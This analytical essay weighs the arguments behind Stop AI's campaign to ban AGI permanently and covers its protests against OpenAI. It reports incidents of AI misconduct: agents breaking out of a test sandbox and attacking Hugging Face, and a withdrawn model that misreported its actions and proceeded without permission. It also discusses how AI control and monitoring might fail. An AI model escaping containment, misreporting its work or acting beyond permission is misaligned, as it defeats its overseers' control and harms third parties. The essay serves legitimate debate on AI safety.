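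More realistic tests can also be more dangerous. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test of their hacking abilities and attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) concluded that the company should not rely on isolation alone to contain its models. OpenAI now trains its most advanced models without live internet access, and has teams of its strongest models try to escape to find gaps in its containment. These precautions are sensible, but a model without internet access is in a very different situation from one that millions of people use online.

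Tests are much better at showing that a model is unsafe than that it is safe. In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests. The blogger thezvi recounts in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* that the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had done, and sometimes went ahead with a task without asking permission. A developer who takes such results seriously can avoid many bad releases.

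### Is the risk of extinction above 99%?

A lack of proof that AGI is safe doesn't make extinction likely, let alone 99% likely. One reader of Ellen's post summed up the release's argument as "you can't prove it, therefore I'm right". Ellen repairs the argument by pointing out that even a small yearly risk can add up to near-certainty over time.

The hazard rate is the chance that a disaster happens in a given year if it has not happened before. If *p*₁ is the hazard rate in the first year, *p*₂ in the second, and so on, the total risk over *T* years is:

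1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) … (1 − *p*_T)

How large this gets depends on whether the hazard rate falls over time, and how fast.

| Yearly risk of extinction | Total after 100 years | Total after 1,000 years | Total after 10,000 years | Total reaches 99% after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1%, constant | 10% | 63% | over 99.99% | about 4,600 years |
| One in a million, constant | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | about 4.6 million years |
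| 0.1% for ten years, then halving every decade | 2% | 2% | 2% | never |
| 0.1% divided by the number of years since the start | 0.5% | 0.7% | 1% | about 10²⁰⁰⁰ years |

If the risk halves every decade, the first decade adds about 1%, the second 0.5%, the third 0.25%, and the total never goes above 2%. Ellen's argument therefore works only if the risk doesn't fall this quickly. Even a slow fall may make "eventually" too far away to matter. In the last row, the total reaches 99% long after the Sun has made the Earth uninhabitable.

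Readers of the post gave reasons to expect the danger to fall. One argued that a capable AGI would work to make its own failures rarer, and would divide control among several agents so that the others could stop any one that went wrong. Most of the danger would then come in a fairly short period after AGI became powerful enough to kill everyone. Another pointed out that failures in computer chip factories don't build up until they kill all the workers, because people and automated systems notice errors and correct them.

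Ellen replied that chip factories are safe for people partly because they depend on people. A factory that killed too many workers would soon have none, and it also needs suppliers, builders and power stations that humans run. An AGI that could maintain itself would not need any of them. Its own control system would then be the only protection left, and that system could not correct harmful effects it failed to detect. (Ellen also relies on Forrest Landry's argument that such machinery would evolve towards conditions lethal to humans.)

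The factory example is weaker than it looks because the people in it can stop production, and the dispute is about a world in which they no longer can. Dividing control among several agents works only if they rarely fail together, which is the same weakness Butler and Finelli found in voting programs. But Ellen has to show more than that undetected failures are possible, because the yearly chance that they kill everyone would have to stay high enough, for long enough, to add up to 99%. Ellen doesn't estimate that yearly chance.

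Some recent evidence suggests that the hazard rate might not fall by itself. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI has found its models get harder to monitor as they become more capable. Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, also argued that even a fully aligned system, one that behaves as people intend, could escape human control if its abilities far exceeded what people can understand. If developers keep building stronger systems, the yearly risk could rise for a while. It might still fall later if they stopped at some level of capability and spent decades improving their safeguards.

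The release also quoted AI experts who put the chance of extinction at 14–30%. Ellen conceded that this range mixed the mean of one survey with the median of another, smaller one whose participants had largely selected themselves. The 14% was rounded from 14.4% and came from a 2023 survey by AI Impacts, a research group. It referred to extinction or similarly severe disempowerment within the next 100 years, so it doesn't directly contradict the release's own figure, which is for what happens "eventually". If the risk continued at the same yearly rate after that, the total would reach 99% in about 3,000 years. But AI Impacts did not say that it would continue, and the median answer in the same survey was only 5%.

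Any constant risk eventually adds up to 99%, including the risk from asteroids and supervolcanoes that humanity already faces without AGI. It would be more useful to compare the total risk with AGI to the total risk without it, over a period that people care about. AGI might help prevent some of the other disasters, though it could also make some more likely.

The 99% figure probably hurt the group's credibility. One sympathetic reader warned that even natural supporters in PauseAI would have to say they disagreed with it. Another thought people would see a bold red "99%", find that few experts believed it, and dismiss the group as cranks. Ellen accepted much of the criticism of the release's style but still defended the number. The written proposal doesn't include the figure, though Stop AI writes there that AGI "is going to cause our extinction".

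An estimate of 99% is reasonable only for someone who already believes the hazard rate will stay high. A campaigner could stop citing the 99% figure and still have a strong case for stopping, since hardly anyone would board a plane with a 5% chance of crashing.

### Would this standard forbid aeroplanes?

The first premise demands a standard of proof that looks impossible for any technology to meet. Nobody has proof that a bridge or a vaccine will stay safe forever. People are right to fly even though nobody has proven that aircraft software meets its official standard. Regulators ask for less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of flight, which nobody can test for. Littlewood and Strigini write that because nobody could prove in practice that the software met this requirement, certification relied on some other, insufficient method.

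Stop AI's best reply is that extinction allows no second attempt. By Littlewood and Strigini's figures, software that exactly met the aviation standard would still have about a 10% chance of at least one catastrophic failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. Society tolerates this risk because investigators can find the cause of a crash and the manufacturer can fix the other 999 planes, but nobody would be left to do the same if an AGI killed everyone.

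This reply justifies holding AGI to a far stricter standard than aircraft, but not requiring proof that it will stay safe forever. An AGI with a one-in-a-trillion total risk of causing extinction would fail that test, as would one with a one-in-two risk. If the safer one could also cure most diseases, refusing to build it would let many people die for almost no gain in safety.

Scientists started up the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva in 2008 even though some people feared that its collisions might create a black hole that would destroy the Earth. Physicists at CERN, the laboratory that runs the collider, had to address this fear beforehand, so they could not test it by running the machine. They argued that cosmic rays had been causing collisions at least as energetic for billions of years, and that the Earth and the stars were still there. This was good evidence but not proof. There is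 no comparable natural record for AGI, so the case for building it would need a different kind of evidence, and it is unclear what that could be.

A ban would also fail this standard, because nobody could prove that it would last forever. A government might leave the treaty, or a secret laboratory might break the law. If the chance of someone building AGI despite the ban were 0.1% a year, the formula above would give a 63% chance of it happening within 1,000 years. Stop AI admits that its campaign may fail, but says it is "worth trying if we are all going to die".

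That is a reasonable attitude to a ban. People can repair a failed ban unless its failure leads straight to AGI, and a ban that lasts only 200 years would still protect several generations. But this defence relies on comparing the risks of two policies, without requiring proof about either. If campaigners may judge the ban by its likely results, developers can fairly ask them to judge an AGI the same way.

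Ellen's version of the ban already allows for this, since it would lapse if someone could guarantee a long-term risk below "some reasonably tiny" threshold. Ellen doesn't say what the threshold is or how long "long-term" is, and how hard the test would be depends heavily on both. If the limit were 1% over 1,000 years and the hazard rate were constant, the yearly risk could be at most about one in 100,000. Supporting that figure with tests alone would take some 300,000 system-years without a failure.

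### Safe enough, or safe forever

Since tests alone can't provide such a guarantee, some researchers want to combine them with mathematics. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues proposed that developers build a mathematical model of how an AI's actions affect the world, and specify which effects are acceptable. A separate program would then check the AI against both and produce a proof that others could inspect. The proof might show that the AI never causes an unacceptable effect, or only that the probability of one stays below a stated limit. The second kind of proof is close to what Ellen asks for.

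Littlewood and Strigini pointed out that a proof applies to a formal model of a product and its surroundings, and the real product may behave differently. They thought proofs might eventually give almost complete assurance for small, well-understood problems, but knew of no such problems at the time. Eighteen years later, they noted that the methods had improved, but that nobody was collecting records of how often a "proved" property turned out to be false. In the 2040 example, the inspectors could check every line of the mathematicians' proof and still miss something the mathematicians had left out of their model of the world. Ellen's objection to mathematical proof is strongest on this point, because a proof about an AGI that acts across the whole economy would need a model of nearly everything.

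Safety cases are a less ambitious approach. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines them as structured, defensible arguments that a system is "acceptably safe" to deploy in a given context. Engineers already use them in other dangerous industries. A safety case can combine tests, proofs, monitoring and physical barriers, and whoever writes it has to explain how each piece of evidence supports the conclusion. It applies to one system in one setting and would need revising if either changed.

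OpenAI has begun to adopt the idea of safety cases. Its post of 28 September 2026, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for good results. OpenAI's guidelines cover technical safeguards, operating practices and investigations of incidents in which a model misbehaved. But the company called full safety cases an "aspirational north star", because new and complex behaviour appears at each level of capability, which makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power. thezvi was unsure that the plan would be enough, but thought that fully carrying it out would be a huge improvement on current practice.

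According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Backs Federal AI Safety Framework As Capabilities Race Ahead*, Altman said that OpenAI already writes safety cases before training runs that it expects to make its models much more capable. He added that "pacing" AI development does not mean stopping it. In November, OpenAI said it could not yet fully rely on a model's alignment to prevent harm during the research phase, so it depended heavily on security and isolation. A Stop AI member could quote this as an admission, and the company does seem to agree that its current evidence falls well short of proof.

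OpenAI concludes from this that nobody should pursue fully autonomous self-improvement, in which AI develops better AI without human involvement, "unless and until it can be done safely", as quoted in Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*. The proposal from Altman and Brockman that InfoCom covered is also conditional. Developers would have to show adequate safeguards before their models crossed each capability threshold, and the limits could change as confidence in the safety methods grew. The two men left open how to enforce the limits.

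A safety case is only as trustworthy as the people who judge it. At OpenAI, an internal advisory group may review the company's decisions, and a committee of its foundation's board oversees them. Both belong to the organisation that wants to build the system, so campaigners have good reason to want outside inspectors with the power to refuse approval. But regulators could require such inspectors without permanently banning AGI.

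If the evidence can't support a very strict safety requirement, Littlewood and Strigini see three options, which are to use the system with limited confidence, not use it, or set a less strict requirement, at least at first. They regard the last option as a social and political decision about acceptable risk, which engineers should not disguise as a technical finding. The public could reasonably decide that no current safety case for AGI is close to good enough. To rule out every future safety case as well, Stop AI must also claim that nobody could control an AGI even in principle.

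## The claim that AGI cannot be controlled even in principle

A system can be safe even if nobody can prove it, and researchers might one day find better evidence of safety than tests. To justify a permanent ban, Stop AI therefore needs the stronger claim that the control problem has no solution, which Ellen has argued for years. If she is right, the mathematicians in the 2040 example are like an inventor who claims to have built a perpetual motion machine. A patent examiner can reject the machine without finding the faulty part, because it would break the laws of physics, and an AI regulator could reject the safety proof in the same way. Stop AI's rule that regulators must believe control is impossible would then be as reasonable as hiring patent examiners who accept thermodynamics.

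Ellen divides the claim into two parts. AGI is "uncontainable" if nobody can ever guarantee that its long-term risk of killing everyone stays below some reasonable limit. It "converges" on extinction if that risk also rises towards certainty the longer AGI exists. Ellen thinks uncontainability alone is enough reason never to build AGI. But the group's 99% figure also depends on convergence, since a risk might still be small even if nobody can guarantee a limit on it.

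### Substrate-needs convergence

The argument for convergence comes from Forrest Landry, a philosopher and systems theorist whom Ellen calls a mentor. They call it substrate-needs convergence, "substrate" being the material that something consists of. Ellen's version in *Why Stop AI is barricading OpenAI* runs roughly as follows:

1. Machine parts consist of hard, stable materials such as silicon. Producing and maintaining them takes extreme temperatures, harsh chemicals and other conditions that kill people.
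2. The parts vary. An AGI keeps learning new code and copies it onto hardware that differs slightly from one unit to the next.
3. Some variants happen to change their surroundings in ways that help them last or multiply. These variants become more common.
4. The AGI's control system cannot correct enough of these changes.
5. The surroundings therefore drift towards what the machinery needs, and people die out.

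The AGI doesn't have to want any of this. Ellen compares the process to dinosaurs evolving feathers without planning to fly. Good intentions would not prevent it either, because selection would gradually shift the AGI's goals towards the needs of its parts. Ellen's example is *Toxoplasma*, a parasite that makes infected rats lose their fear of the smell of cats. A rat is far more capable than the parasite but cannot find and remove it.

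### Which machines the argument covers

Ellen and Landry define AGI as machinery that can learn across domains and can maintain and produce all its own parts without people. Stop AI's public threshold, an AI smarter than all human experts, is very different. A model could be smarter than every expert while running in a data centre that people built, power and repair. People could still switch it off, and it would gain hardware only if companies bought more.

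The argument is therefore compatible with a policy that Stop AI doesn't consider: allowing very capable AI but never letting machines run the whole supply chain from the mine to the chip factory. Ellen expects companies to keep replacing workers wherever machines are cheaper, until the economy no longer needs people. That is plausible, but it is a prediction about business and politics. A law that kept human workers in chip factories would probably be easier to enforce than a compute cap of 10¹² FLOP.

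### Could anything suppress the selection?

Each step of the argument is open to question, even for fully self-sufficient machinery. Chip factories already use furnaces at around 1,000°C and gases that are deadly in tiny amounts, yet people live nearby because the heat and gas stay inside. Ellen accepts that machinery can control temperature and pressure locally, but expects countless subtler conditions to escape. One critic asked why the machines wouldn't use the rest of the solar system instead. Ellen compared this to expecting an invasive species in Australia to move to another island, since even if some left, others would stay.

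Computers can also copy code almost perfectly, which ought to limit the variation. With a 256-bit checksum, the chance that random damage goes unnoticed is about one in 10⁷⁷. A critic similarly argued that a well-designed AGI could keep its copies intact until the end of the universe. Ellen replied that a learning system changes its code on purpose, and that a checksum doesn't show whether a change is good or bad. A hard drive can store a harmful program without error. Designers might address this by letting an AGI learn new facts and skills while keeping its goals and inspection software fixed. Ellen's answer is that the same code can have new effects when its surroundings change. That is true, but fixed code leaves less variation for selection to act on.

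The third step is hard to dispute once parts vary and pass on their differences. Suppose one part in a billion is a harmful variant, and that it multiplies faster than ordinary parts by a fraction *s* per generation. After *n* generations, the ratio of harmful to ordinary parts has grown by a factor of (1 + *s*)ⁿ. If inspectors remove a fraction *c* of the harmful parts in every generation, the factor becomes:

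[(1 + *s*)(1 − *c*)]ⁿ

The variant then declines whenever *c* is greater than *s*/(1 + *s*).

| Growth advantage per generation | Generations to go from one in a billion to half of all parts | Share that inspectors must remove per generation |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | about 2,100 | just over 1% |
| 10% | about 220 | just over 9% |
| 100% | about 30 | just over 50% |

Landry estimates that the whole process would take less than 500 years. Ellen repeats this estimate without a calculation, but gives reasons for the speed, such as that factories can produce hardware in days to months while people take decades to grow up. At one generation a month, variants with even a 1% advantage would take over in about 175 years, so the estimate isn't absurd if nobody removes them. But the table also shows that inspectors don't have to catch everything. Ellen thought that almost all the machines would have to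 show restraint, but this simple model doesn't require that.

The model assumes that inspectors have some chance of recognising each harmful variant. Ellen would reply that selection favours the variants that inspectors miss, for which *c* is zero. In her view, closer inspection doesn't help much, because tracking the side effects of one piece of code takes many other pieces, which have side effects of their own.

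However, an AGI wouldn't need to track every cause if it could monitor the result. A thermostat keeps a room at 20°C without tracking each draught. Wiping out humanity by changing the environment would take a large change, such as thinning the oxygen or poisoning the water, and instruments could detect this long before everyone had died. Ellen replies that correction takes time, and a small change can set off a much larger one before the control system responds. Ellen also argues that a control system that holds the machinery back for the sake of humans burdens the machinery, much as a faulty immune system harms the body by killing useful gut bacteria, and expects selection to remove it.

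The human body has a similar problem. Its cells vary and divide, and a cell that ignores the body's limits on growth gains an advantage over its neighbours. In many people the controls eventually fail, and they get cancer. But elephants have dozens of times as many cells as people and seem to die of cancer less often, apparently because they evolved stronger controls. Selection among the parts doesn't always defeat control by the whole. (The comparison is too kind to AGI in one respect. Evolution had millions of elephants to work with, and those with poor controls died young. A single planet-wide AGI would get no such practice.)

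Other critics pointed to restraint in human societies. One gave the example of India, where people have declined for thousands of years to eat most cows, despite being far more intelligent than them. Ellen answered that cows and people need almost the same environment and benefit each other, whereas self-sufficient machines would gain nothing from people. Another critic thought that an AGI that cared about people would foresee the problem and prevent it. Ellen thinks this assumes the ability that is in dispute. But if the argument is sound, such an AGI could presumably also work it out and shut itself down while it was still able to.

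Ellen accepts that control is never complete and that what matters is whether the control available exceeds the control needed, but estimates neither. When one reader found the conclusion more asserted than proven, Ellen replied that critics must first show that the forces of selection are simple enough for the machinery to model. A company that wants to build AGI can fairly be asked to show this, but someone who claims that control is impossible has to prove that too. So far the argument supports only the weaker conclusion that control might fail.

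### The missing proof

Some readers thought Ellen was claiming to have a mathematical proof, which Ellen denied. Ellen said Landry had worked through the argument in a formal notation that was not mathematics, and the two stopped using the word "proof" because it misled people. One critic who looked into Landry's 517-page book on metaphysics complained that it uses words such as "theorem" and "axiom" in unusual senses. Ellen agreed that busy researchers could not be expected to master it, and wanted others to help translate the argument.

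*Formalize the hashiness model of AGI uncontainability*, a call for collaborators on a project Ellen led, acknowledges that nobody had yet proved uncontainability mathematically from sound premises. The project planned to start from a simple model that Landry had distilled from his argument during five conversations with the researcher Anders Sandberg. In this model, mathematical functions represent the AGI and its control system. A function is "hashy" if it mixes information thoroughly, as a hash function does when a tiny change in the input alters the whole output. Sandberg wanted to find out how far a control system can keep the output acceptable as the functions become more complex and more hashy.

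Such a model could let people calculate whether control is "enough" rather than argue about it. The team would still have to show that an AGI's effects on the world resemble a hash function, and many effects don't. For example, engineers can predict what a dam will do to a river without tracking every drop. The team hoped to draft at least one paper by April but left convergence on extinction for later work, so even a sound theorem from this project would not have proven the conclusion about extinction.

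The announcement for the *Limits to Control Workshop*, planned for June 2025 at the University of Louisville, listed both Landry and Sandberg as participants. HΩ's page for the workshop lists a paper on control limits by Sandberg, Aybars Kocoglu and Thibaud Veron as "forthcoming". It is unclear whether the paper has since appeared, or whether anyone outside the group has reviewed a formal version of Landry's argument.

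### Yampolskiy's perpetual safety machine

Ellen also relies on Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who has collected many proposed limits on the control of AI. *Why They Disagree* (2025) lists the premises of his argument from a podcast interview. Yampolskiy compares permanent control of AGI to a perpetual motion machine, calling it a "perpetual safety machine". He argues that developers would have to write the most complex software ever and keep it free of bugs for a hundred years or more. Nobody has done this, and formal verification can approach certainty but never reach it. A system that modifies itself could also store parts of its code outside what its developers had verified.

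The comparison to perpetual motion is weaker than it sounds. Physicists reject perpetual motion because it would violate laws they have tested for well over a century, and no comparable law rules out safe AI. Safety also doesn't require software without bugs. Airliners fly with plenty of minor bugs, and their designers try to make sure none can bring down the plane. A small flaw in an AGI might do far more damage, especially if the AGI looked for flaws to exploit, but this would have to be shown for a particular design.

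Yampolskiy himself seems to leave some hope. In Scientific American's *AI Safety Research Only Enables the Dangers of Runaway Superintelligence*, the philosopher Tamlyn Hunt recounts a friendly argument in which Yampolskiy said that safety research might raise the chance of a controllable AI from 1% to perhaps 2%. Hunt suggested that one in a trillion was more realistic, and Yampolskiy replied, "So you're telling me there's a chance." Even a 2% chance is incompatible with control being impossible in principle, though such terrible odds are a good reason not to build AGI now.

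Hunt believes the control problem has no solution, because a superintelligence would exploit any hole in a safeguard, however small. Jan Leike, then OpenAI's head of AI safety, told him that nothing in the real world is perfect, only "good enough" or not. Yet Hunt asked only for a pause on frontier development while the world debates safety.

### What the halting problem rules out

Some researchers have tried to use computer science to prove that AGI cannot be controlled. Haider's *The Impossibility of AI Containment* describes a proof that Alfonseca and colleagues published in 2021, based on the halting problem, which is to decide whether a given program will ever finish. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do this correctly for every program.

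A short program could search the even numbers from 4 upwards for one that is not the sum of two primes, stop searching if it finds one, and then run a final line that harms people. To say whether this program is dangerous, a safety inspector would have to settle Goldbach's conjecture, which has been open since 1742. A programmer could put the same harmful line at the end of any harmless program, so a perfect test for harm would solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

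But the proof rules out only a test that gives the right answer for every program. It is easy to see that a program that prints "hello" and stops is harmless. Inspectors can also use a cautious test, which approves a program only if they find a proof that it is safe. They would reject the Goldbach program and many harmless ones, but would never approve a program that breaks the safety rules they wrote down. In 2009, researchers in Australia completed a computer-checked proof that seL4, the core of an operating system, does what its specification requires. The proof covered about 8,700 lines of code, which were written with the proof in mind.

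An AGI would be vastly harder to verify than seL4, and nobody knows how to write "does not harm people" as a precise specification. These obstacles are serious, but they don't come from the halting problem. To satisfy a conditional ban, developers would have to verify only the AGI they wanted to switch on.

Two papers from 2026 extend the older result to modern AI. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) attributes the difficulty to the software that connects a language model to tools and outside memory. One pass through a model is a bounded computation, but a model with unlimited outside memory can in principle run any program. The paper argues that nobody can decide or certify the safety of such an agent after the fact, and also examines which results still hold when the agent's resources are finite. Every real agent has finite resources, and inspectors could in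 principle follow a closed computer until it stopped or repeated an earlier state. This is impractical, because one gigabyte of memory has about 2 to the power of eight billion possible states, but it matters for a claim about what is possible in principle.

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) deals with systems that modify themselves, which is closer to Ellen's concern. It relies on Rice's theorem, which extends Turing's result to every non-trivial property of what a program computes. Under certain assumptions about how the system changes, no algorithm can certify once and for all that the system will keep a safety property. The paper adds that this does not mean self-modifying systems are unsafe. Developers could reject any modification that came without a new proof of safety.

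An AGI that had to approve its own successors would face a further obstacle. Haider gives the example of Deep Thought 1.0, which acts only when it can prove that the results will be good, and tries to build the more powerful Deep Thought 2.0. By Löb's theorem, a consistent formal system cannot in general prove that everything it proves is true. Deep Thought 1.0 therefore can't assume that whatever its successor proves is true. It could build a successor that uses weaker rules of proof, but the rules would weaken with every generation. This is a problem for an AGI that improves itself forever without supervision, but much less of one if people can stop after the second version.

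Haider defines complete control of an AI as predicting all of its actions and ensuring that it meets safety requirements in every possible scenario, and concludes that this is impossible. But programmers can sometimes ensure that a program meets a requirement without predicting its actions. They can't predict the moves of a strong chess program, for example, but they can make sure that it never plays an illegal one. Haider recommends monitoring, human oversight and other ways to manage the risk, and doesn't call for a permanent ban.

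### Why "never" needs more than impossibility

A critic told Ellen that it would be better not to call the problem logically unsolvable when arguing for a ban. In the critic's view, the arguments showed at best that it was unsolvable in practice, which would still make building AGI unwise. Ellen replied that this would also justify doing everything possible to restrict AI companies. He is right about present policy, but practical obstacles can shrink, so they support a ban that ends if someone overcomes them.

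If AGI cannot be controlled, a conditional ban would last as long as a permanent one. Keep the Future Human, a proposal for international limits on AI, would let an agency raise its compute limit if doing so were safe, for instance because of provable safety guarantees. If no such guarantee can exist, the agency would never have a good reason to raise the limit. Someone who is sure of Ellen's conclusion therefore loses nothing by accepting a conditional ban, unless officials might approve a false proof.

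That danger is real because companies would have billions of dollars riding on the decision, and few outsiders could check a proof about something as complex as an AGI. A permanent ban would guard against this, but it would also mean rejecting a sound proof. This seems a better argument for a permanent ban than substrate-needs convergence, because it relies on the familiar weaknesses of regulators rather than on a disputed theory of machine evolution. But stricter inspections and a longer wait could also reduce the danger.

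### Permanence without urgency

Landry's argument also gives little reason to hurry. In the post about the October 2024 sit-in, Ellen doesn't say how long extinction would take, but explains elsewhere that "long term" means infinite time in theory and decades to centuries in practice. Even Landry's 500-year limit starts only once machinery can sustain itself.

The press release for the sit-in was much more urgent. It cited AI experts for its warning that AGI could arrive that year, so the organisers may not have been sure of it themselves, but they used it to call people to the gate. Ellen rejected the forecast by contrasting AGI with AlphaGo, the program that mastered the board game Go. AlphaGo could improve by playing against itself on a simulated 19-by-19 board, but an AGI would need a lot of tinkering and learning to cope with a much larger and messier world. Ellen also noted that researchers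 had been promoting powerful AI as imminent since 1956.

The year ended without an AGI, though this is weak evidence about later years. The disagreement shows that the case for a permanent ban and the case for an immediate one rest on different premises. Someone who expects AGI within two years and thinks making it safe will take twenty should want an immediate pause, but not necessarily a permanent one. Someone who accepts every step of Landry's argument and expects self-sufficient machinery in a hundred years should want a permanent ban, though they could spend a decade negotiating it.

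Ellen could connect the two by arguing that the point of no return, when people can no longer switch the machinery off, comes long before extinction. This would be a good reason to act early, but how early depends on when machines could run their own mines and factories, and the theory of convergence doesn't give a date for that. Ellen had other reasons for joining the campaign in 2024, and told readers who did believe in short timelines that they should act too.

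The difference also mattered for the group's legal plans. Kirchner and Reichstadter intended to plead necessity, the defence that they broke the law in an emergency to prevent a greater harm. A process that might take 500 years is hard to present as an emergency. Ellen instead based the defence on harms that Ellen believed OpenAI was already causing, such as disinformation and deepfakes.

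## Blockades and a hunger strike (September 2024 to October 2025)

Stop AI blockaded OpenAI offices three times in its first autumn. On 12 September 2024, members blocked the road in front of 1515 3rd Street in San Francisco. On 24 September and 21 October, they blocked the entrance to another OpenAI office, at 575 Florida Street. Stop AI gave these dates on an event page inviting supporters to the trial, which it then expected in January 2025. The page lists Kirchner and Reichstadter as the defendants for all three blockades but doesn't give the number of people who joined them.

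The table lists the best-documented actions up to the autumn of 2025. The hunger strike belongs in the table only loosely, because Reichstadter didn't mention Stop AI in his statement about the strike and accounts differ on whether he was still a member at the time.

| Date | Place | Action | People | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 September 2024 | OpenAI, 1515 3rd Street | Road blockade | At least 2 | Criminal charges |
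| 24 September 2024 | OpenAI, 575 Florida Street | Entrance blockade | At least 2 | Criminal charges |
| 21 October 2024 | OpenAI, 575 Florida Street | Entrance blockade | At least 2 | Criminal charges |
| 10 January 2025 | OpenAI, 1455 3rd Street | Lawful protest with signs | 18 on the event page | No blockade planned |
| 22 February 2025 | OpenAI, 1455 3rd Street | Rally and chained doors | About 35, five of them at the doors | Three arrests |
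| 1–30 September 2025 | Anthropic, 500 Howard Street | Hunger strike | 1 | No response from the company's chief executive |

### Arrest, release, arrest

The organisers intended the October sit-in as the first of many. According to their press release, they would go back to the gate each time they were arrested and freed, until a court kept them in jail to await trial. At the trial they would plead necessity and tell a jury why they had done it. If the jury acquitted them, they thought they might be able to block AI companies' doors as often as they liked.

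An acquittal decides only one case and doesn't bind other courts, so police could have arrested the defendants again the next morning.

The plan also stalled early. The courts did not keep the founders in jail, and both were back outside OpenAI in February 2025 with charges from the autumn still pending. A court held Reichstadter without bond only in December 2025, after he returned in apparent violation of a judge's order. The trial was also delayed, and no member stood trial in San Francisco until 2026. The wait of well over a year was a serious problem because the trial was the defendants' main platform, and Kaufmyn told KQED that they saw a credible risk of human extinction "within the next one to three years".

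The defendants didn't deny blocking the doors. They told KQED they were taking their misdemeanour charges to court to raise awareness. Reichstadter thought the blockades had worked by that measure, since they had "gotten attention around the world" and led to Altman's subpoena. But he didn't claim that they had slowed OpenAI down, despite the promise in the press release that a small group could "very easily" stop AGI this way.

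The blockades probably did little to slow OpenAI down. The company had several buildings, and its staff could do much of their work on a laptop at home, so blocking an office for an afternoon would have caused little disruption. Data centres would have been a better target for stopping the work itself, and the press release mentioned them, but all four blockades took place at offices.

### The chained doors

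Stop AI's best-known blockade took place on Saturday 22 February 2025. Stop AI (2025) had advertised the event as a legal protest and lists 75 attendees, while Golden Gate Xpress' *Protesters gather against OpenAI, show support for Suchir Balaji* reported about 35. According to Fox LA, the group had also announced that at least six people would risk arrest by sitting in front of the doors. Supporters who didn't want a criminal record could therefore stand nearby with a sign.

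Reichstadter put a steel chain through the handles of the front doors and locked it, while Kirchner spoke through a bullhorn. Five people stayed at the entrance. According to the San Francisco District Attorney's *Jury convicts woman of trespassing and interfering with business* (2026), OpenAI called 911, and the officers told the protesters that they were on private property but could carry on if they moved a few feet to the public pavement. They refused, and police arrested three of the five and cut the chain. The three were probably Reichstadter, Kaufmyn and Derek Allen, since reporters describe police detaining each of them.

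The offices were closed for the weekend, so the chain kept hardly anyone from work. The protesters could also have made the same speeches from the pavement. They must have wanted to be arrested, as the October plan suggests.

The event was also about the death of Suchir Balaji, a former OpenAI researcher who had accused the company in The New York Times of breaking copyright law. The turnout is therefore a poor measure of support for a permanent ban. The medical examiner ruled Balaji's death a suicide, but his mother disputed this, and the protesters wanted a federal investigation. Stop AI's event page stated as fact that someone had killed him, while Kirchner said on the day only that the evidence was suspicious and that the case needed a full investigation.

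Most of the group's protests were smaller and lawful. Stop AI put the word "LEGAL" in the title of its 10 January 2025 protest and promised that nobody would block a road or an entrance. The page for another protest lists 23 people as going. Judging by the February event, perhaps half of those listed on these pages turned up.

### Sharp's methods, with very few people

Gene Sharp's catalogue, which the founders consulted, contains 198 methods of nonviolent action. Commons Library, a website for activists, lists his three classes: protest and persuasion, such as marches and vigils; noncooperation, such as strikes and boycotts; and intervention, such as sit-ins, hunger strikes and seeking imprisonment.

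Stop AI used the first and third classes and largely skipped the second. Jamila Raqib of the Albert Einstein Institution, which Sharp founded, argues in *AEI's Jamila Raqib in Waging Nonviolence* that marches and rallies rarely force change unless they belong to a broader strategy of withdrawing cooperation, applying economic pressure and disrupting key functions. OpenAI depends on the cooperation of engineers, paying customers, chip suppliers and investors, but the few outsiders protesting at its gate had no cooperation to withdraw.

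Ellen wanted many communities to restrict the companies' access to data, hardware and customers after the sit-ins. This plan is mostly noncooperation, and it needs allies such as artists, unions and people who live near data centres.

Another of Reichstadter's models was the 1963 campaign against segregation in Birmingham, Alabama. In *Day 16 hunger strike, Guido Reichstadter interviewed*, he says that 5,000 schoolchildren were arrested there and that this led directly to the Civil Rights Act. Historians usually give a lower number, but the children did fill the city's jails, and President Kennedy proposed the bill a month later. The campaign also boycotted downtown shops and made demands that the shopkeepers could meet, such as desegregating their lunch counters. The shopkeepers agreed within days of the mass arrests. Three arrests were too few to fill a jail, and OpenAI could not have met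 Stop AI's main demand without closing.

### Twelve million people

In its written proposal, Stop AI set a target of 3.5% of the population in peaceful protest and wrote that "we can stop AI development" once the group reaches it. Extinction Rebellion, a British climate group to which Morgan compares Stop AI, had already popularized this figure among activists.

The 3.5% figure comes from the Harvard political scientist Erica Chenoweth. Chenoweth and Maria Stephan compared 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006, and found that 53% of the nonviolent ones succeeded, compared with 26% of the violent ones. Chenoweth later noticed that none of the campaigns in the data had failed if at least 3.5% of the population actively took part at their peak.

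These campaigns all aimed to bring down a government, drive out an occupier or create a new state, not to outlaw a technology. Stop AI tries to make its own case comparable by calling the US government tyrannical "because they refuse to protect us against the harms of AI", but two sentences later it says it would prefer friendly relations with governments.

The difference matters because a dictator needs soldiers and officials to obey orders to stay in power. When millions of people are in the street, some of them are the soldiers' relatives, and the soldiers may refuse to shoot. An elected government that ignores a protest about AI is in much less danger, since it can usually wait for the crowd to go home.

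In a 2020 paper for Harvard's Carr Center, Chenoweth warned that the 3.5% rule describes past campaigns and doesn't guarantee the outcome of future ones. At least one movement, in Bahrain from 2011, failed even though over 6% of the population took part at its peak. Most successful campaigns never reached 3.5%, and Chenoweth thought that momentum, organisation and strategy probably mattered as much as size. Chenoweth also found that nonviolent campaigns have done worse recently, with fewer than 34% of those since 2010 succeeding.

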